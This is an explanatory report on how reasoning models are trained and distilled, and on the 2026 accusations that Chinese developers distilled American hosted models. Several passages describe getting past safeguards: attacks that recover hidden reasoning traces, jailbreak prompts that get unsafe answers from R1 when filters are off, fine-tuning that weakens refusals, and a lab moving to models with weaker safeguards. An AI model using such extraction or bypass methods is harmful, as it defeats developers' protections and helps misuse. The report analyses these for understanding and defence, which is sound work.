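Some of the behaviour that made R1-Zero famous appeared before its reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and checked its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

The Qwen models had an even bigger head start. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five sets of maths problems. It averaged 33.1% when given only the question and 7.9% when the question came with DeepSeek's instruction to separate the reasoning from the answer. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of problems, it reached about 40% either way. A team would therefore measure a gain of about 32 points if it started with DeepSeek's instruction, but only about 7 if it started with the bare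 question. Most of the larger gain would be accuracy the model had lost because the instruction didn't suit it.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would make them less like a raw pretrained model than V3-Base is. A small Llama model from Meta, by contrast, gained very little from the same kind of training. It gained much more when the researchers first pretrained it further on mathematical text.

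*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that some Qwen models got better at maths even when trained with random rewards. A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so it can't teach a model any maths. The improvement must have another source, such as training making a useful behaviour the model already had more common. Correct rewards may still help, but a team that tests a new method only on Qwen models needs to check that its gain is larger than the one random rewards would produce.

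*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes a more general case that this training mostly brings out what a model could already do. It uses a measure called pass@k, in which a model gets *k* attempts at a problem and succeeds if any of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

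```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The trained models did better than the pretrained models they came from when given one attempt, but worse when given many. The pretrained models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The paper concludes that the pretrained model sets the limit and that training makes its best answers more frequent. Distillation, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning from the teacher.

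This fits with how GRPO works, since the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if the model never solves a problem. But pass@k counts lucky guesses as solutions, and a model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the answer when it is a short number. Pass@k is also a poor measure of practical value, because most people want a correct answer the first time. Raising the first-try success rate from 5% to 80% would be a large improvement for them even if the model had learned nothing new.

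Others reject the conclusion itself, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does in its title. A model could get past its starting limit by improving on easier problems until it occasionally solved a harder one, which it could then learn from. A short training run might end before this happened.

Tang and colleagues, mostly from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, studied the question in a much larger and longer run. They trained a model with a trillion weights on 320 Nvidia H200 chips, using no human-written solutions. They reported that the model first extended the range of problems it could solve, in a phase they called "discovery", and then became more reliable within that range during a longer "sharpening" phase.

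This supports the view that long training can do more than make existing answers more frequent. But Tang and colleagues describe discovery as unlocking dormant abilities, which is close to the position they are answering. The disagreement is partly about whether something a model could do in principle, but almost never did, counts as an ability it already had. It will be hard to settle with models pretrained since R1's release, because their training data may include many published reasoning traces.

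The size of the starting model made a clear difference in their experiments. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the trillion-weight model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, while a related model with 104 billion weights scored 71.2%. R1-Zero had scored 77.9%. On AIME 2026, the larger model scored 84.2% and the smaller one 65.3%.

If the pretrained model contributes most of the ability, the spread of weights and the spread of recipes are more closely connected than they look. A developer that releases a strong pretrained model also releases the abilities that others can bring out with further training. That training can take little compute for a small model, as Oat-Zero's 216 chip-hours show. Someone who has the recipe but only a weak model gains much less from the recipe.

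### What nobody can withdraw

GRPO and its corrections no longer depend on DeepSeek's paper. Hugging Face maintains TRL, ByteDance's cloud business hosts verl, and OpenRLHF is a separate open-source project, so no single publisher could remove all three libraries. Someone could also rewrite the method from scratch, since the Simple-GRPO project at Fudan University needed only about 300 lines of core code, according to Ji and colleagues. By November 2026, the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) presented Dr. GRPO and DAPO as standard tools, each of which changes one or two terms in GRPO.

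Training problems have spread in the same way. About 72,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 129,000 problems came mainly from the set that Hugging Face had published for Open-R1. That set drew on an earlier collection, NuminaMath. Deleting any one of these sets would leave many of its problems in the others. Programs for checking answers are public too, including Hugging Face's Math-Verify, which several of the projects used.

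These materials cover only part of what DeepSeek did. The reinforcement-learning runs in the table used automatic checks, mostly for maths, so they didn't test the later stages that made R1 a useful general assistant. Those stages depended on examples and reward models that DeepSeek did not release.

None of the runs in the table used a model of R1's size either. The teams could have downloaded V3-Base, but they would also have needed hundreds of chips and software that stayed stable on them. Tang and colleagues had trouble with stability because they used one program to write answers quickly and another to adjust the weights, and rounding made the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences built up during training. In tests on the 104-billion-weight model, training with the standard method collapsed within about 800 steps, and an existing remedy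 only delayed the collapse until around step 2,700.

Tang and colleagues fixed the collapse by taking the current probability from the program that adjusts the weights and using more precise arithmetic in the two calculations where rounding errors grew fastest. Both changes are simple to make once someone has traced the collapse to rounding. Now that they are published, other teams can apply them without having to find the cause themselves.

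## How much of a model's ability can be learned from its outputs?

DeepSeek released R1 alongside six smaller models that had learned to reason from R1's answers. The best of them at maths had about a twentieth as many weights as R1 and scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with R1's 79.8%. A student model can therefore come close to its teacher at a skill the training examples cover well. It learns much less about everything else, and the result depends heavily on what the student could already do.

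### How a student learns from a teacher

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer first collects questions, sends them to the teacher, and saves its answers along with any visible reasoning traces. The developer then discards bad answers, for example by comparing maths results with known solutions or by running code. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

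An older form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The text shows only the token the model picked. Each form has its own loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

```
Matching probabilities:
L_prob(θ) = E[ Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | q, c_<t) · log( p_T(v | q, c_<t) / π_θ(v | q, c_<t) ) ]

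Fine-tuning on text:
L_text(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(c | q) ] = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(c_t | q, c_<t) ]
```

Here `q` is the question, `c` is the teacher's full response, `c_t` is its *t*-th token and `c_<t` is everything before that token. The teacher's probability for a token *v* is `p_T`, and the student's is `π_θ`. The first loss is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. The second falls as the student becomes more likely to write exactly what the teacher wrote. Zhang and colleagues give this second loss as the standard one for fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

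Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "wait" 25% and "but" 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The first loss at this position is about 0.12, and training on it moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the developer has only the text, and the teacher wrote "so", the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training on this loss makes "so" more likely, but the text doesn't include the probability the teacher gave "wait".

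Over many answers, the teacher would write "so" about 70% of the time and "wait" about 25%. The average text loss would be about 0.87, which equals the first loss plus a constant 0.75 that training the student can't change. Training on enough text therefore pushes the student in the same direction as training on the probabilities would, but it takes more examples.

Only the teacher's developer, or someone else who has its weights, can match its full probabilities. Some APIs have reported probabilities, but only for a few of the most likely tokens. The teacher and student must also split text into the same tokens, or their probabilities won't correspond. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text avoids both problems, so it works even when the teacher is a rival company's hosted model.

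Both of these losses train the student on text the teacher wrote, so the student gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a method in which the student writes the answers and the teacher evaluates each token. This gives the student far more feedback than a single reward at the end of an answer. But the developer again needs the teacher's probabilities, now for the student's text, so the method is much easier to use with an open-weight teacher than with a hosted one.

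### What the examples cost

Collecting a large set of reasoning traces is cheap compared with training a leading model, even though the traces are long. For example, 100,000 traces of 8,000 tokens each total 800 million tokens, which cost $16,000 at $20 per million output tokens.

A length of 8,000 tokens is realistic for hard problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from maths contests held in 2024, with under 7,000 on the simpler ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of them. At the same success rate, a developer who kept only correct answers would need about 162,000 attempts to get 100,000 traces, and the cost would rise to about $26,000.

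The fine-tuning also takes little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so one pass over 800 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations for a student with 32 billion weights. That is about one six-hundredth of the 10²³ operations that Cottier required for a model to count as GPT-3-like. Developers usually make several passes. They must also pay staff to choose the questions and check the answers.

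A developer pays for each of a teacher model's answers only once. According to Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can save an American model's solution to a hard problem and reuse it to train a local system.

### R1's smaller models

DeepSeek trained its six students by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems. It used no reinforcement learning. The table compares the students with R1, with an ordinary chat model from OpenAI, and with the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

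| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Student, Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
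| Student, Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The most useful comparison is between two Qwen models with 32 billion weights, one trained on R1's traces and the other through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model trained on traces did better on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained only by reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still not match a distilled one.

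That doesn't make distillation the better method overall, because the student benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done to train R1. A later reinforcement-learning method, VAPO, also improved on the earlier reinforcement-learning result, reaching 60.4% from the same starting model. DeepSeek wrote that going further may still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning. The two methods also work well together, as DeepScaleR showed with the smallest student.

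The transfer can be uneven. The smallest student, for example, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on science questions and LiveCodeBench.

### A thousand examples or a hundred thousand?

Soon after R1's release, several teams found that a student could learn to reason from far fewer than 800,000 examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality. The first traces came from one of Google's Gemini models, and those in a later version of the dataset, s1K-1.1, came from R1.

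Muennighoff and colleagues also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. This often led the model to check its answer and fix a mistake. The technique, called budget forcing, raised the first version's AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, so part of the published result came from how they ran the model rather than from what it had learned.

The LIMO project trained a model on only 817 examples. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning methods, reports that it outperformed earlier models trained on more than 100,000. OpenThoughts and Light-R1 used large sets of R1's traces. Zhang and colleagues collected the teams' own results, and the table shows those for models all trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

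| Project | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 44.5% | 94.8% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3% | not given | 93.0% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% | 64.3% | not given |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% | 49.3% | 90.6% |

The larger sets had a hundred times as many examples but added only 11 to 16 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, OpenThoughts did no better than s1K-1.1. Light-R1 beat OpenThoughts with fewer examples, perhaps because it used only maths problems, while OpenThoughts also covered code, science and puzzles.

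Light-R1's team also put a lot of effort into finding hard problems. It had a small reasoning model try a million maths problems, then had R1 answer only the ones the small model usually failed. For a second round of training, the team kept about 3,000 problems that were difficult even for DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student.

The small sets also took more work than their size suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 questions from 59,000, and LIMO's team started with tens of millions of problems. The team also collected solutions from human experts and several models, including R1, and studied what the good ones had in common. Someone who downloads the finished set benefits from this work without having to repeat it.

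Some of the scores may be too high because of contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions or close variants of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, only the reports on Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly described properly removing questions that appear in popular tests. Light-R1's team found some MATH-500 questions in several public datasets, including OpenThoughts, Bespoke-Stratos and Open-R1. This didn't help OpenThoughts much, if at all, since its MATH-500 score is the lowest in the table.

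OpenThoughts' score was almost 19 points lower on the newer AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which could be a sign of contamination. But LIMO's score also fell, by more than 12 points, even though its team had removed test questions, so some of the drop probably has other causes, such as harder problems. Each contest has so few problems that all of these differences are uncertain.

### Style, skill and the student's starting point

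*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave researchers good reason to doubt that a student model could learn much from a better model's outputs. It tested open models with up to 13 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the students were about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the students had copied its confident style but had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The paper recommended building better pretrained models instead.

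R1's students did much better, and the most obvious difference is the traces. ChatGPT's answers usually showed a finished explanation, while R1's traces also show false starts, checks and corrections. A student can learn those habits and use them on new problems. The other differences were that developers could automatically discard wrong answers in maths and code, and that the students started from much better pretrained models.

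The last change may matter most. Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 examples can't contain much mathematics, so the Qwen model probably already had most of the ability it needed to get their result. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also covers the s1 experiments, concludes that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, the examples mainly teach the student to use an ability it already has.

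DeepSeek's table supports the idea that the student limits how much can be learned from a teacher. The Qwen students all had the same teacher, but their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6% depending on their size. OpenThoughts' examples produced a similar gap, with a student of 7 billion weights scoring 31.3% and one of 32 billion scoring 68.0%. Pretraining also matters, since DeepSeek's Llama student with 70 billion weights did no better at maths than its Qwen student with 32 billion.

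A developer can raise this limit by using a better student or adding reinforcement learning. AM, the largest distillation set Zhang and colleagues list, has 1.4 million examples. A Qwen student with 72 billion weights trained on it scored 76.5% on AIME 2024, only about three points below R1. But the 2023 warning still applies to knowledge, because a student is unlikely to learn thousands of obscure chemistry facts from algebra examples, however good their reasoning.

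A developer can therefore copy a specific skill much more easily than a whole model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems, but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing.

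### Does hiding the traces help?

If traces are good training material, a developer could try to protect a model by hiding them. OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models a summary of the reasoning instead of the exact trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much this protects the models' hacking abilities from being copied.

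OpenAI trained student models, all starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some students were trained on what a user normally sees, which is the teacher's final answers, summaries and tool use, while others were trained on its exact reasoning traces. After fine-tuning, the students with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning.

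That further training removed much of the advantage. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student that had seen exact traces then led only at the largest inference budget tested, where a model could use the most computing power on a task. The student that had seen summaries did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports only that the advantage persisted at higher budgets, which makes the case for hiding traces sound stronger.

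OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking ability, and the result supports a modest version of that claim. Hiding traces makes a rival do more of the training itself and may lower the best performance its model can reach. That could matter a lot for the hardest attacks, where an attacker would probably use a large budget. But a rival with enough chips for reinforcement learning can replace much of what the exact traces would have taught, and may end up with a better model for everyday use.

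The comparison also measures only what exact traces add to summaries and answers. A developer would need to know how much a student learns from the summaries and answers alone before deciding that a hosted model with hidden traces is safe from distillation. Researchers had already distilled such a model in 2024. According to Clubic, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model.

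It is also unclear why traces are so valuable. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points out that studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning have produced conflicting results. If traces mainly save a student some reinforcement learning, hiding them delays a rival and raises its training costs. If they also contain ways of reasoning that the student would never discover, hiding them could keep the student from reaching the same level. OpenAI's result fits the first explanation at small budgets but does not rule out the second at large ones.

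Hacking may be an unusually easy case for the rival, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. In fields without a quick automatic check, such as laboratory biology, reinforcement learning would be a poorer substitute for the traces, so hiding them might offer more protection. OpenAI's study covered only programming and cybersecurity.

Hiding traces now also doesn't remove the ones already public. Besides AM's 1.4 million examples, the public set Synthetic-1 contains 894,000 examples distilled from R1. If DeepSeek stopped showing R1's reasoning, anyone could still train a student model on these sets.

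### Do safeguards pass to the student?

A hosted model's safeguards include filters on the developer's servers as well as the model's own refusals. A student model doesn't acquire the filters, because they aren't part of the text it learns from. The filters can provide most of the protection. DeepSeek's service checks users' messages against a list of keywords and has another model review suspicious conversations. In the company's tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without this system and 4.3% of the time with it.

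A student could learn to refuse requests, but only if its training examples include refusals. Examples chosen to teach maths or programming usually don't, and a developer that keeps only correct solutions will discard any refusals. OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive work may learn skills that also help with attacks. The teacher's refusals don't prevent this, because the student can learn those skills without the teacher ever answering a harmful question.

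An experiment by the AI company CTGT suggests that a teacher model's unwanted habits don't necessarily pass to a student either. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to models based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On their scale, the teacher's answers were 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on comparable questions about other subjects. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the original gpt-oss model.

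The test covered one kind of task, and CTGT sells AI models for finance, so it has an interest in showing that distillation is safe for its customers. Censorship also differs from safety training, but both mostly affect answers to particular kinds of questions, so a student trained on examples about company accounts would have little chance to learn either. Yu and colleagues also found that a model trained on its own outputs scored as high as one taught by the DeepSeek model, so the stronger teacher may have contributed little here.

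The student may already refuse dangerous requests because of earlier safety training, but Hossain and colleagues found that further training can weaken these refusals even when the examples are harmless. A developer who wants a distilled model to refuse such requests therefore has to test it again after distillation and probably repeat some of the safety training.

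## Can developers stop others from distilling their models?

American AI companies forbid customers from using their hosted models to train competing ones, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies say these rules have not kept rival developers out. Hiding reasoning traces and banning accounts can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a determined rival can still collect useful answers.

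### The accusations

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It claimed that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is a request and the model's answer.) Seven months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic named seven companies and gave much larger numbers:

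| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
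| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw in June. By then, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models.

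Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work and saving exchanges for training. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot's customers in one ten-day period.

OpenAI published its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described attempts to extract the reasoning traces that the company hides from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group of these accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether one organisation was behind all the activity. Its numbers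 are small compared with Anthropic's partly because it counted only requests that fitted a particular pattern.

Google has also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

The US government has made the broadest claims. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

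### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from partners who saw the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has published only a description of it, so outsiders can't check it. OpenAI disclosed even less. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

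Some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, independent researchers showed in early July that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This confirms that the extraction was possible, but not who did it. A former Alibaba engineer has also described to Reuters how a team can use an American model's solutions to train a local system. At least some Chinese developers therefore probably distil American models, but how much they do it and how much they benefit are much less certain.

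The accusers also have something to gain. Unauthorised distillation could help competitors undercut Anthropic as it prepares to go public, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a reason to keep them, arguing that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. These interests give the company a reason to present the largest plausible numbers, though they don't make the accusations false.

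A count of exchanges also poorly measures how much ability a rival gained, because it includes several kinds of use. Anthropic reports that Z.ai used most of one batch of about 3 million exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Grading and engineering help can improve a model, but they differ from copying Claude's answers into a training set.

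The benefit of distillation doesn't grow in proportion to the number of exchanges. DeepSeek trained all six of R1's smaller versions on 800,000 examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues got good maths results from 1,000. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would therefore be far more than it needed to teach a model a few skills, so the later ones may have added little. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their own distillation experiments, but these can't show how much Qwen or Kimi improved.

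A more basic problem is that the agencies' advisory is unreliable on which model contributed to which, though it may still be right about the overall pattern. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later models in the same families, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, but they date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 was available. Their list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download.

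The accounts also differ on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3. The security agencies repeated the claim. Anthropic mentions only its Opus models when describing Moonshot's campaign, and says that Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5 but gave up. The White House may have had other evidence, but when it made the accusation, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four weeks in total because of the suspension in June. Moonshot could have collected examples for fine-tuning in that time, but it had probably already finished most of K3's training.

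### Denials and counter-accusations

China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to contain Chinese AI companies, according to NDTV Profit. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation but declined to comment on Anthropic's September report. DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment on the report.

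V3-Base could have picked up phrases from OpenAI's models without anyone distilling them on purpose, because its pretraining data included web pages with answers those models wrote, according to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*. Shared phrases therefore have a possible innocent explanation. DeepSeek's test on an older Qwen model also supports its claim that it has a working method of its own, but the test can't rule out that the company also collected answers through fake accounts.

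Other critics argue that the accusers object to a normal practice. Tian Feng, formerly of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. Fudan University (2026) likewise describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American laboratories have recast as theft.

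Some Americans in the industry partly agree. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the open Olmo models, calls distilling hosted models a long-standing grey area. Olmo's developers used outputs from both open and closed models, and Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron series from Chinese open-weight models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered that AI companies generally distil.

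Defenders of the accusations try to separate acceptable distillation from the unacceptable kind. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) defines "adversarial distillation" partly by who benefits, as unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or companies under its control. Under that definition, the same conduct by an American company might not count as adversarial. Anthropic puts more weight on conduct and defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. Its complaint is strongest where it alleges fraud, such as opening accounts with stolen credit cards, because fraud is wrong even if distillation is acceptable.

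The property argument is weaker, because the companies trained their own models on text that other people wrote. In October, the owners of copyrights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million, alleging that it used the lyrics as training data, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. A company that defends training on other people's writing will struggle to explain why nobody may train on its model's output. But this doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place, or whether distilled models are less safe.

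### Banning accounts

A single request from a distiller can look like any other customer's, so developers look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic searches for large numbers of similar requests about a narrow skill, and for accounts that share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times. The security agencies also recommend checking for new accounts that immediately use as much of the service as they can.

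Bans work poorly against a company that can open thousands of accounts. Distillers often use proxy services, which resell access to American models through networks of fake accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its requests to a second pool.

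The published numbers give little sign that bans have reduced distillation overall. Anthropic's count of distillation exchanges rose from 16 million in February to about 190 million in September, although some of the increase may come from better detection. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable, and reported that attempts increased significantly over the summer.

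Stricter detection would also flag more honest customers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 15,000 are distilling its model, and a detector wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand. It would flag about 100,000 honest users, more than six for every distiller. The developer could ask everyone it flagged to prove their identity, as Anthropic now does in some suspicious cases, but that burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that companies had achieved "mixed success" in their efforts to stop misuse, and that they had to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

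A defence at one company can also send distillers to another. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills, but the model's safeguards interfered. Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about distillation, which could help them recognise the same group on several services. The group could still choose whichever model has the weakest protection.

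### Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

Developers can also make the answers less useful as training material. OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the exact trace. This protects the trace only if users can't get the model to reveal it, and for much of 2026 they often could.

OpenAI tested its defences with adaptive automated attacks. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning behind the current answer, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

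These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself, against attacks it had thought of. Even at 0.2%, a million attempts would produce about 2,000 traces, twice as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used. OpenAI would probably notice most of those attempts and ban the accounts. The greater weakness is that one method can work well even when the average success rate is low. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 variations against Claude, found a few that worked and used those in a larger campaign. A developer therefore needs to know the success rate of the best attack as well as the average.

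A student model can still learn from the answers and summaries, but hiding the exact traces limits it somewhat. In OpenAI's experiment, students trained on exact traces kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning when they could use more computing power on a task.

These defenses also make models less useful to honest users. A customer who sees only a summary of the reasoning can't check each step for mistakes, and a researcher has less material for studying how the model reasons. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API customers from editing the earlier parts of some conversations. This blocks a common way of extracting the reasoning, but presumably also hinders developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons.

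The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A developer could reword an answer to remove useful detail, cut it short or insert mistakes. A student model trained on such answers should learn less, or learn the mistakes.

Deliberately giving suspected distillers worse answers would work best where mistakes are hard to detect. In maths and programming, a distiller can check answers automatically and discard the wrong ones. The agencies themselves warn that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to spot such countermeasures. The recommendation also carries the greatest risk for honest customers. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would be paying for worse answers, and probably wouldn't notice if the changes were subtle enough to fool a distiller.

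### Conversations that others have saved

A developer can ban a distiller only if the distiller uses its service, and some distillers don't need to. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from apps and proxy services that people used to reach Claude, which logged their conversations. These users may have been ordinary programmers with real questions, whose use would not have looked like distillation.

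Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations. If so, MiniMax could get training data from customers who pay to use the service.

Hiding a model's traces still offers some protection when resellers sell logs of its conversations, because a log can contain only what the service sent to the user. To stop the sales, a developer would have to find the resellers and cut them off, and by then each may already have months of conversations.

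None of these defences can recover outputs that someone has already collected. Banning an account does not delete the answers its user saved, and a better way of hiding reasoning protects only future traces. Deleting the answers would not change a model already trained on them. If that model's developer has released the weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai often do, nobody can recall it.

### Laws and sanctions

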